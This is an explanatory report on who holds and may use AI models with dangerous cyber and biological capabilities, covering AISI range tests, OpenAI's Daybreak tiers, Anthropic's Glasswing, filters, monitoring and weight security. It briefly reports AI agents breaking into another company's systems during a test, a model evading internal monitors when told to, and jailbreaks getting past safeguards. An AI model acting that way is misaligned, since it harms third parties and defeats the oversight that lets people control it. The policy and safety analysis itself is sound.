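# Custody of and Access to AI Systems with Dangerous Offensive Capabilities

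## What is being controlled and who could hold it

An offensive-capable AI system is one that can carry out an attack or substantially help with one, such as breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. The debate over custody and access concerns who should hold these systems, who may use them, and who should monitor the holders. The debate is hard because the capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for protection as well as attack. A bank looking for flaws in its own software does much the same technical work as a criminal looking for a way into the bank, so a ban on the capability would deny it to both.

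The debate became practical in 2026, when developers restricted access to their models on a larger scale than before. In April the US company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work, under Project Glasswing. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but limited its most advanced cyber functions to approved testers. Developers first applied restrictions on this scale to computer attack, so most of the evidence comes from that field.

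Custody means physical and legal control of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. The custodian, which may be a company, an agency or some other body, can run, copy, change or delete the model. Access means permission to use a model that someone else holds, usually over the internet. A person with access sends requests and gets answers, and the custodian can end that access at any time.

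### The same skill from two sides

Some software flaws let an outsider make a program do things its owner never intended. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to prepare. An exploit is a method or program that uses a flaw to break into or damage a system. An attack on an organisation usually takes several steps. The attacker finds a flaw, writes an exploit, takes over one machine and then moves through the network, collecting passwords and permissions until they can reach the valuable data.

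OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a real instance of the opening steps. In tests led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, one whose makers had already put heavy effort into its defences. It combined the flaws into a chain that escaped the sandbox, the sealed compartment in which a browser runs web pages, and ran commands on the underlying computer. Opening an HTML file in the browser was enough to trigger the chain. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to root, the account with full control of the machine.

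An attacker can use chains like these to break into a company's network. When an employee opens a page, the attacker's commands run on the employee's laptop, and from there the attacker can reach the company's servers. The attacker wants the flaws to stay secret for as long as possible, because fixing them makes the exploit useless.

The browser's maker wants to make the same discovery first. A bare report that some code looks wrong can wait behind hundreds of others, but a working exploit proves that the flaw matters. The company's own security staff also have reason to rehearse the rest of the break-in, because a rehearsal shows which passwords would give an intruder too much access if stolen. The defenders then still have to write the repair, check that it breaks nothing else, and install it on every machine. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber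 chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is a new version of an old question. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. Attackers need to succeed only once and can tolerate unreliable tools, while a defender's automated repair can do harm, for example by crashing a hospital's computers. But defenders design their own networks and can monitor what happens inside them. For now, attackers seem able to use AI more freely than defenders, as Dave Chismon, a senior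 NCSC official, argued in September 2026 (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

In biology, as in software, the same help from a model can serve defense or attack. A scientist developing a vaccine may need to grow a virus, and may ask a model why a culture keeps failing or what an odd result means. The same answers would help someone who wanted to release the virus but lacked the practical experience to produce it. A software maker can often release a fix within days, but a new vaccine takes at least months, and people must then agree to take it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was already strengthening its protections in June 2025, when its models were approaching the level of biological capability it rates as High.

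### What the systems could do by December 2026

Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government set up in 2023. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced models in cyber, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. To test cyber capabilities, it builds ranges, which are whole simulated networks that a model has to work through alone, planning the attack and recovering when a step fails.

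In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range consisting of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had deliberately built the network with a route for the attacker. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

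AISI also tracks the longest cyber tasks that models can finish with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the February projection too.

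On 1 December the institute published results from a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI spent five months on it, built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and had the NCSC review the design, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. Three OpenAI models attempted it:

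| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

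Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, which affect how widely the result applies. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures measure what the models can do and are weak evidence of what a member of the public could get them to do. The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching it and responding, so the test does not show whether the models could have stayed hidden. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, so the result is better evidence about moving through a protected network than about getting into one from outside. The network was smaller than most real ones, with no cloud systems or human users, which meant fewer ways in but also less ground to cover.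 AISI believes the models can probably do more than they did in this test.

OpenAI had reached a similar judgement about its own product three months earlier. Its Preparedness Framework, a company policy dating from December 2023, sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are and ties stronger protections to higher levels. As OpenAI defines it, a model is at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest, if it meets either of two conditions:

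- It can find zero-day vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

Earlier OpenAI models had rated no higher than High. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it said it believed Astra had reached that level. Part of the evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI then assembled a set of 20 more recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and it also found and used two zero-days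 that were not part of the planned test.

The rating measures ability and does not forbid release. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

An outside assessment by the security company Irregular was a little more reserved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but it records no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model succeeded 52% of the time in Irregular's exercises on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the word "hardened", which covers everything from a carefully configured office network to the best-defended systems in the world. AISI's later result supports OpenAI's rating on the condition about complete attacks. Neither set of tests shows a model defeating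 an alert security team on one of the best-defended networks.

### Five things a custodian can control

Talk of "controlling a model" runs together several objects that need different kinds of protection.

Control of a model starts with its weights, the computer files that let anyone with a copy run the model without its developer. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can recall the copy. Custodians guard weights like other valuable secrets. For example, OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Some developers publish their weights, and nobody can later restrict the use of these open-weight models.

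Access over the internet is easier to manage because the custodian can open and close accounts, limit what each can do, and log users' requests. But securing the weights does not stop a customer from passing an account to someone else. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC counted illegal resellers of model access, along with cheap open-weight models, among the causes of a rise in attacks that autumn.

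Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a deployed model refuse, block or report dangerous requests. They don't remove the underlying ability, as the AISI test showed by switching them off. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, also get past them. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A person who holds the weights can go further and retrain the model until it stops refusing, so the safeguards that restrict users do little to restrict custodians.

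Developers also make specially trained variants. Security professionals have little use for a model that declines to discuss exploits, so OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests. Two customers with "access to Astra" can therefore be using tools of very different power, and an overseer who tests only the public version learns little about the Daybreak version.

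A model's outputs are also sensitive, because anyone who obtains a working exploit or a list of unpatched flaws can use it without the model. The two zero-days that Astra found in V8 are a small example. Until the browser's maintainers could issue a fix, OpenAI held sensitive knowledge that closing a user's account or encrypting the weights would not have protected. A large store of such findings would be worth stealing on its own, although it would lose value as defenders patched the flaws and would not give the thief the means to find more.

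Even a custodian who controlled all five would control only its own model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was not the result of a leak from Anthropic, solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos. Diffusion is the spread of a capability beyond the restricted group, whether by independent development, copying or theft. Lohn treats it as a matter of degree, from controlled access through limited control to proliferation of the models.

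### The candidate custodians

Proposals for who should hold offensive-capable systems fall into six groups:

- The developer keeps the weights of the model it trained and decides who may use it.
- A national government takes the weights into its own hands, or takes over the decision about who may use them.
- Licensed holders may keep or use a system if they meet conditions set by law, and lose the right if they break them.
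- An international body holds the systems, or inspects those who do, on behalf of several states.
- Everyone may have the capability, through published weights or widely sold access, while society puts its effort into stronger defences.
- Nobody holds it, because developers keep the dangerous abilities out of their models or do not build such models at all.

Different parties can hold custody and control access. For example, a company can keep the weights on its own computers while a government decides which customers it may serve. The possible holders also differ in how they might want to use the capability. Lohn points out that states are the only attackers that can claim a legitimate use for offensive cyber operations. A government that took custody would therefore acquire a weapon it might use, as well as a hazard to guard.

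Three questions divide the supporters of these arrangements, and people who agree on the technical facts still answer them differently.

How long a restriction lasts depends on how quickly rivals and open-weight developers catch up with the leading models. If they catch up within months, holding a model back gives defenders little more than time to repair their systems. If catching up takes years, control over a few custodians could shape who has the capability at all. The speed of progress on AISI's ranges offers some evidence but does not settle the question, because those results track the leading models and not how closely others follow.

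Vetting means checking the identity, purpose and security of would-be users before giving them access. The people doing it have to tell defenders from attackers, whose requests may look alike, and then rely on the approved organisations to keep their accounts safe. Strict vetting turns away small hospitals and independent researchers who need the help, but loosening the checks lets in some attackers.

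Custodians can run a model with its safeguards off, so the safeguards don't protect against misuse by the custodian. A company might favour its paying customers or cut corners on security, and a state might use the system for espionage or against its own citizens. Publishing the weights removes the danger of a monopoly, but no one can withdraw the capability afterwards.

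## How access is restricted technically

A company that sells access to a model over the internet can check users when they apply, when they log in and each time they send a request. It can also review an account's past activity. OpenAI's cyber programme, for example, combines these checks, and the company changed it several times in 2026.

OpenAI began planning Trusted Access for Cyber in late 2025, after its models had improved quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports scores of 27% in August of that year and 76% in November. The programme opened in February 2026 and relaxed some safeguards for security workers who proved their identity. OpenAI then added variants of its models for security work, first GPT-5.4-Cyber and then,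 in May, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August it split the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for people who test systems by attacking them.

### Identity and account security

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. They must then verify their identity, which ties the account to a real person. This deters people who would misuse a model only if they could stay anonymous, and makes it harder for banned users to return.

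The user gives up some privacy and may get no explanation if the check fails. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the reasons for it. Honest users can also lose access because of the company's mistakes. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed Blue access from the affected individuals and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

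An account becomes worth stealing once OpenAI approves it, so individual members must turn on Advanced Account Security and register at least one hardware security key. This small physical device proves at login that its owner is present. The secret inside cannot be copied off the device, so a thief with only the password cannot log in. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify, because the owner may be able to copy it to other devices.

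OpenAI tightened this rule in stages. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced in May that individuals using the company's most permissive models would need Advanced Account Security from 1 June. Under the May rules, organisations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing. In August, OpenAI extended the hardware key requirement to every individual member, giving existing members until 1 October to comply.

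The user must buy and look after the key. Someone who loses it can recover the account with a saved recovery code after a 48-hour wait. Someone who loses every login method and recovery code may lose the account for good, since support staff cannot reset it.

### Approval of organisations and projects

Companies and governments go through a separate review. OpenAI may ask about their security expertise, the defensive work they plan and the workspace they intend to use. A large contract does not guarantee approval.

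Even after an organisation is approved, the relaxed safeguards are off by default. An administrator has to enable them for particular employees or for a particular project within the organisation's API account. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the model.) The user must then turn Daybreak on for each request. This limits how many people can use the permissive version. If an employee in another department leaks the password to an ordinary project, whoever finds it can use only the ordinary model.

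These restrictions create administrative work and some confusion. Much of OpenAI's troubleshooting guide deals with approved customers who received the standard refusals because they used the wrong project, an outdated program or the wrong setting.

Members may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. A request rarely shows who owns the target, so OpenAI also asks for legal attestations. An attestation gives OpenAI grounds to act against a member who lied, but a false one can still work at first.

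### Choice of model variant

What a user can do depends on the model as well as the tier. In May OpenAI illustrated this with an already published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 declined to write a working demonstration of the flaw and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for affected versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the demonstration and a vulnerable test server to run it on, but declined to try the exploit on a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the exploit and used it to break into a test service.

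OpenAI had trained that preview mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Later variants were also more capable. The full version, released in June, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of cyber skills, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August with extra training in finding zero-days and linking exploits.

The gap between the August tiers was very wide for the most offensive tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or getting past a login:

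| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue makes more difference to everyday defensive work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit with standard safeguards and 92% with Blue safeguards. For red-teaming (rehearsing an attack with the owner's permission), the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. A defender without approval can get help finding and repairing flaws but will therefore usually have to prove in some other way that a flaw is exploitable.

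Most Blue members could not yet use Astra in this form by the end of November. OpenAI had planned to extend the model's advanced functions to Blue after a trial with a small group of testers, but its rules still kept standard safeguards on Astra unless the organisation also had Red approval. OpenAI offered cyber access on these terms:

| Access | Who can have it | Checks | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
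| Standard | General users | Ordinary account | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue, individual | Adults in supported regions with an eligible paid plan | Identity verification, account security with a hardware key, review of the application | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Daybreak Blue, organisation | Companies and governments | Review of the organisation and its planned work; an administrator enables chosen users or projects | The same as for individuals |
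| Daybreak Red | Businesses, with some individual exceptions | Separate approval for Red | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as well, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Red | Further approval for this model; requests through the API must come from listed network addresses | GPT-6 Cyber with fewer refusals |

GPT-6 Cyber, in the last row, is the newest addition. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, an announcement of 5 November, OpenAI says it trained the model to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope that researchers set.

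A more permissive variant can perform worse than a less permissive one. In one OpenAI test, which required models to find flaws in a codebase and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

### Filters on requests and answers

Because a model's training to refuse can fail, separate programs check the conversation as well.

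The checking has two stages. A fast classifier, a small program that sorts text by topic, flags anything related to cyberattacks or to biological and chemical weapons and sends it to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The slower model compares the answer with a detailed list of risks and blocks it if the risk is too high. Running this model on every message would cost more and delay users asking about other topics.

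For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read activations, the patterns of numbers inside a model as it works. If the pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while it runs another check on the content, then resumes or ends the answer. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because the patterns differ between models.

For people outside the trusted programme, the filters block large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and the building of exploit chains. Approved users can do more, but some filters still apply to them. In May, for example, Trusted Access still blocked stealing passwords, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. The system may also send Daybreak users' requests to a different model.

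Technical restrictions can interrupt legitimate work. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. It expected some false alarms in tasks with no obvious connection to security, especially when the model worked alone for a long time.

### Monitoring and data retention

Filters that look at one exchange at a time can miss a user who is preparing an attack through a series of questions about code, each of which may seem innocent on its own. To detect this, the provider needs some way to examine past requests together, and the simplest is to keep them.

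Many customers do not want the provider to keep their prompts and answers. Business contracts often include a zero data retention term, under which the provider does not keep either after processing them. Banks and hospitals may need this to meet their own obligations. Security teams may also want it because their requests can contain unreleased code and descriptions of unfixed flaws.

Developers at first limited who could use their strongest models without data retention. Anthropic required its business customers to accept 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI approves customers for zero retention and for Daybreak separately.

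Both companies then looked for a way to check patterns without reading their customers' material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system in which the customer keeps the conversations on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated programs examine related conversations and send OpenAI a short signal with the type and severity of the risk. OpenAI's staff do not see the conversations, even when the programs flag them.

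An organisation must set up this system before it can use GPT-6 Cyber in a project with zero data retention. The arrangement protects confidentiality but leaves OpenAI with less evidence for deciding whether an alarm is real. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant material, but this may mean giving up some privacy.

Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also runs automated checks on data that stays in the customer's infrastructure, but it was not yet available when the company released Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible members of the company's cyber programme who already had zero data retention can keep it in the meantime. Anthropic therefore has no stored conversations to examine from some users of the less restricted model.

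If an approved company built a permissive model into a product and sold that product to thousands of others, OpenAI would have checked the company but none of its customers, and it might be unable to tell which customer had sent a given request. Daybreak's ordinary terms therefore forbid resale, embedding the model in products and any access for outside users. Organisations that also serve the public through OpenAI's API must keep Daybreak in separate, internal projects.

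The rule shuts out small firms that buy their security from a specialist and have no staff who could apply for access. OpenAI makes an exception through a partner programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that can build the models into their products and services. This lets many more organisations benefit from the models, but OpenAI then depends partly on the partners to know their customers.

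### Suspension

When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI's systems may send it for closer automated review, and sometimes for human review. The company looks at behaviour over time, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. It can respond by monitoring the account more closely, applying stricter filters or removing advanced functions, and in serious cases it suspends or bans the account.

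For Astra, OpenAI trained a more cautious mode for accounts it considers high-risk. In this mode, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept. OpenAI can therefore restrict a suspicious user without closing the account, but a legitimate researcher whom it wrongly considers high-risk will lose much useful help.

Banning an account can also punish the wrong people. When a business serves many users through one API account, one user's misuse could get the business cut off. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each user's requests, so OpenAI can act against only the user responsible.

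Access can end without any suspicion of misuse. An individual who turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key can lose Daybreak approval. Even after correcting the problem, the person has to verify their identity and apply again to regain approval.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable is for general customers, and its safeguards block high-risk requests or route them to another model. Mythos has relaxed safeguards and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. The company developed Fable to sell the capabilities of Mythos Preview more widely.

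Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. At those prices, vetting is the main barrier for most companies. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which also covers advanced cyber functions on Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The two forms, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, perform almost alike on most work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards were triggered. For cyber tests, Anthropic reports Mythos's results, including 89.6% on rediscovering known vulnerabilities.

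This design gives ordinary customers nearly all of the model's general ability, and Anthropic doesn't have to train a weaker model for them. But the public product also contains the dangerous skills, and only the safeguards prevent customers from using them. OpenAI's specialised models differ a little, because GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained in attack techniques that the public GPT-5.6 Sol was not. This difference is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI rates Astra itself as Critical for cybersecurity and the general public can use it with standard safeguards.

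### The equivalent for biology

OpenAI and Anthropic run similar programmes for biologists. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research is for life sciences organisations. OpenAI verifies the institution, reviews the intended use and continues to monitor the work. Members use the company's general models and can get some help that its filters would otherwise block, although the most dangerous categories remain blocked for everyone. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets vetted researchers use Mythos 5.2.

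For other users, OpenAI's filters restrict help with dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or scaling up a restricted process. The company is more concerned about persistent attempts than about one bad answer getting through. It assumes that a person trying to make a weapon would need tailored advice at many steps, so repeated refusals and bans should slow them down even if no single filter is perfect.

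SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, tested the safeguards before Astra's release. With them, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, which suggests that honest researchers would be refused slightly more often.

### Security of the weights

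None of these checks binds a person who has a copy of the weights, so custodians have to guard the files separately. RAND, a US policy research institute, set out a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five levels describe the strongest attacker that a custodian should be able to keep out:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
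| SL2 | A skilled professional | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion |

RAND expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level. Anthropic aimed lower when it strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said they were meant to defend against sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly RAND's SL3.

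OpenAI lists the security measures around Astra, including limits on outgoing data, detection systems that look specifically for theft of weights, and a programme for spotting risks among its own staff. An outsider cannot determine a RAND level from such a list, because two companies may both encrypt their weights and restrict access, yet only one may be able to hold out against a criminal group.

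Isolation separates the computers that hold or run a model from the internet and from the company's other networks, so that an intruder who takes over one machine cannot easily go further. A model's weights are very large files, so limiting how fast data can leave the network makes them take longer to steal and gives the security team more time to notice. Encryption makes a stolen file useless without its key, but the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so they need other protection while it runs.

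Some employees have legitimate access, so custodians need separate safeguards for them. A common one is to require more than one person to approve sensitive steps. OpenAI has described such a rule for changes to the code it deploys on its research infrastructure. It acknowledged that these limits slow research and allowed exceptions where it could substitute other controls. The strength of a custodian's rules therefore depends partly on how many exceptions it makes.

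### What OpenAI added for Astra

OpenAI strengthened its internal controls before releasing Astra, partly because its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test earlier in 2026. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. Some larger runs stayed on hold for longer, and one major run restarted on 28 August.

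OpenAI then applied new rules to its internal use of Astra. It encrypted the model's checkpoints and let fewer people and systems access them. Before employees could use an Astra model widely, the model had to pass tests of whether it stayed within restrictions and go through a period of limited use. OpenAI also began to monitor all internal work in which Astra used tools, for example to run programs. The monitoring can alert a staff member, who can stop the work. OpenAI paused projects that did not meet these rules until they did.

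For outside users, OpenAI added a monitor for cases where the model exceeds its instructions, even when the user has done nothing wrong. It checks the model's written reasoning and actions for signs of this, such as an attempt to delete data the user never mentioned, and can pause the conversation if it finds something serious. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may then be able to review what happened and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

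The monitor runs alongside the model and does not approve each step in advance, so some harm may happen before it reacts. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to avoid detection in tests, Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. This weakens a safeguard that depends partly on reading the model's reasoning. However, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break restrictions without being told to.

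OpenAI tested its defences against misuse by having automated attackers and people try to break them. One part of the automated testing used about 200,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. The searches found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms also tested the defences. They had more information about the filters than an ordinary user has, and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

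### Protected hosting

A government may want to use a model on its own territory, or on computers it trusts, while the developer wants to keep the weights to itself. Protected hosting is meant to satisfy both. The model runs in a secure data centre, the government's staff send it requests and receive answers, and nobody on the government's side can copy the weights.

Confidential computing could make this safer by using chips with a sealed area whose contents even the computer's operator cannot read. Before the custodian releases the key to the weights, the chip proves that it is genuine and is running approved software. The weights can then be read only inside the sealed area. OpenAI described confidential computing as an emerging technology that could protect both weights and customers' data, and listed it among the measures that advanced AI infrastructure would need.

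Simpler forms of separate hosting already exist. Customers can use Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, but OpenAI still decides whom to approve. OpenAI also offers some models with processing in a chosen country, such as the United Arab Emirates, although GPT-6.1 Terra does not support processing there.

Hosting a model close to an ally can make the weights harder to protect, because each new site adds buildings and staff that the custodian has to trust. The ally's requests may reveal weaknesses in its own defences, so control over stored data is important. The custodian can also still withdraw the model. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, and customers who had never held the weights had no copy to use instead.

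## The case for leaving custody with the developers

Developers designed most of these restrictions and still run them. Defenders of this arrangement argue that the company that trained a model is its best custodian, at least for now.

The developer knows the model better than anyone else. It has tested the model with the safeguards off, and it sees which requests get past the filters. It already holds the weights, and handing them to an agency or a licensed holder would create another copy and another group of staff to trust. Users' requests pass through computers that the developer controls, so it can notice misuse and suspend an account within minutes.

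A developer can also act before any law exists. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, and by the day of the announcement its partners had already been using the model for several weeks. A legislature would have needed longer than that just to define the capability.

The argument from speed is the strongest of these. The argument from knowledge is incomplete because a company can understand its model well and still know little about the attackers. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, point out that the US government has classified intelligence about threats and knows better than developers do which systems its agencies depend on.

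### The theory of differential access

Differential access is the policy of giving defenders better or earlier access to a capability than likely attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, published a framework for it in 2025, before Glasswing or OpenAI's programme existed. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarises the framework.

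IAPS thought developers were asking only half of the right question. They considered how attackers might abuse a capability, but rarely whether important defenders could use it safely. Refusing everyone is also risky, because the capability may spread to attackers anyway. Defenders would then face AI-assisted attacks without comparable tools, a situation IAPS calls an "offensive overhang". Even its most restrictive approach therefore tries to get some benefit to defenders:

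| Approach | Capabilities it suits | Who gets access | Example from IAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower risk, such as those already common in open-weight models | Everyone, or chosen defenders whom the developer encourages to adopt the model | Many start-ups and established vendors get early access and financial incentives to build security products for critical infrastructure |
| Manage access | Medium risk | Vetted defenders, with more freedom for the most trusted | Security researchers may write exploits to help secure open-source software, while the developer monitors their use |
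| Deny by default | Highest risk, such as a system that gives a criminal group the abilities of a state | A very small number of defenders | The operator keeps the system to itself and stages realistic attacks on other organisations' networks as a service to them |

A developer chooses between these approaches by looking at the model, the possible users and its own goals. To rate the model, IAPS suggests a scale like the one AISI uses, from 0 (no cyber skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating should be its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another is rated 5. The developer should also account for customers who make the model more capable by adding tools or training it further.

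IAPS judges possible users by their maturity, meaning how well they can use a powerful model and keep it secure, and by how much other people depend on them. A company that makes a widely used operating system scores high on both. A small water utility may be vital to its town but have nobody who could run the model or protect the account.

The developer's goal then narrows the choice. A developer that wants fewer flaws in open-source code should favour researchers and the maintainers of that code, while companies that monitor networks for others are a better choice if the goal is to help defenders catch intruders faster.

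Under this theory, the strongest tools tend to go to organisations that already defend themselves well. IAPS recognises that restrictive schemes could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and recommends favouring defenders whose work also protects others, such as software suppliers. The policy is fair only to the extent that those others actually benefit. The theory also leaves open who the custodian should be. IAPS wrote it mainly for developers, but in its deny-by-default example the operator could be a government.

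### How Anthropic set up Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first release of Mythos Preview was close to denial by default. The company had concluded that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Anthropic expected others to reach the same level before long, including some who might not be careful, and wanted the makers of critical software to fix its flaws first.

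Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services run large cloud services; Nvidia, Broadcom and Apple design chips or devices; and Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco sell security or networking products. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could scan their own systems and open-source code, examine compiled programs without the source code, and carry out simulated attacks.

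Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the trial period. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations, $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners were to share information and good practice as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

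The company did not intend to run such work alone permanently. It suggested that an independent body that brings together companies and public organisations might be best placed to run it in the medium term.

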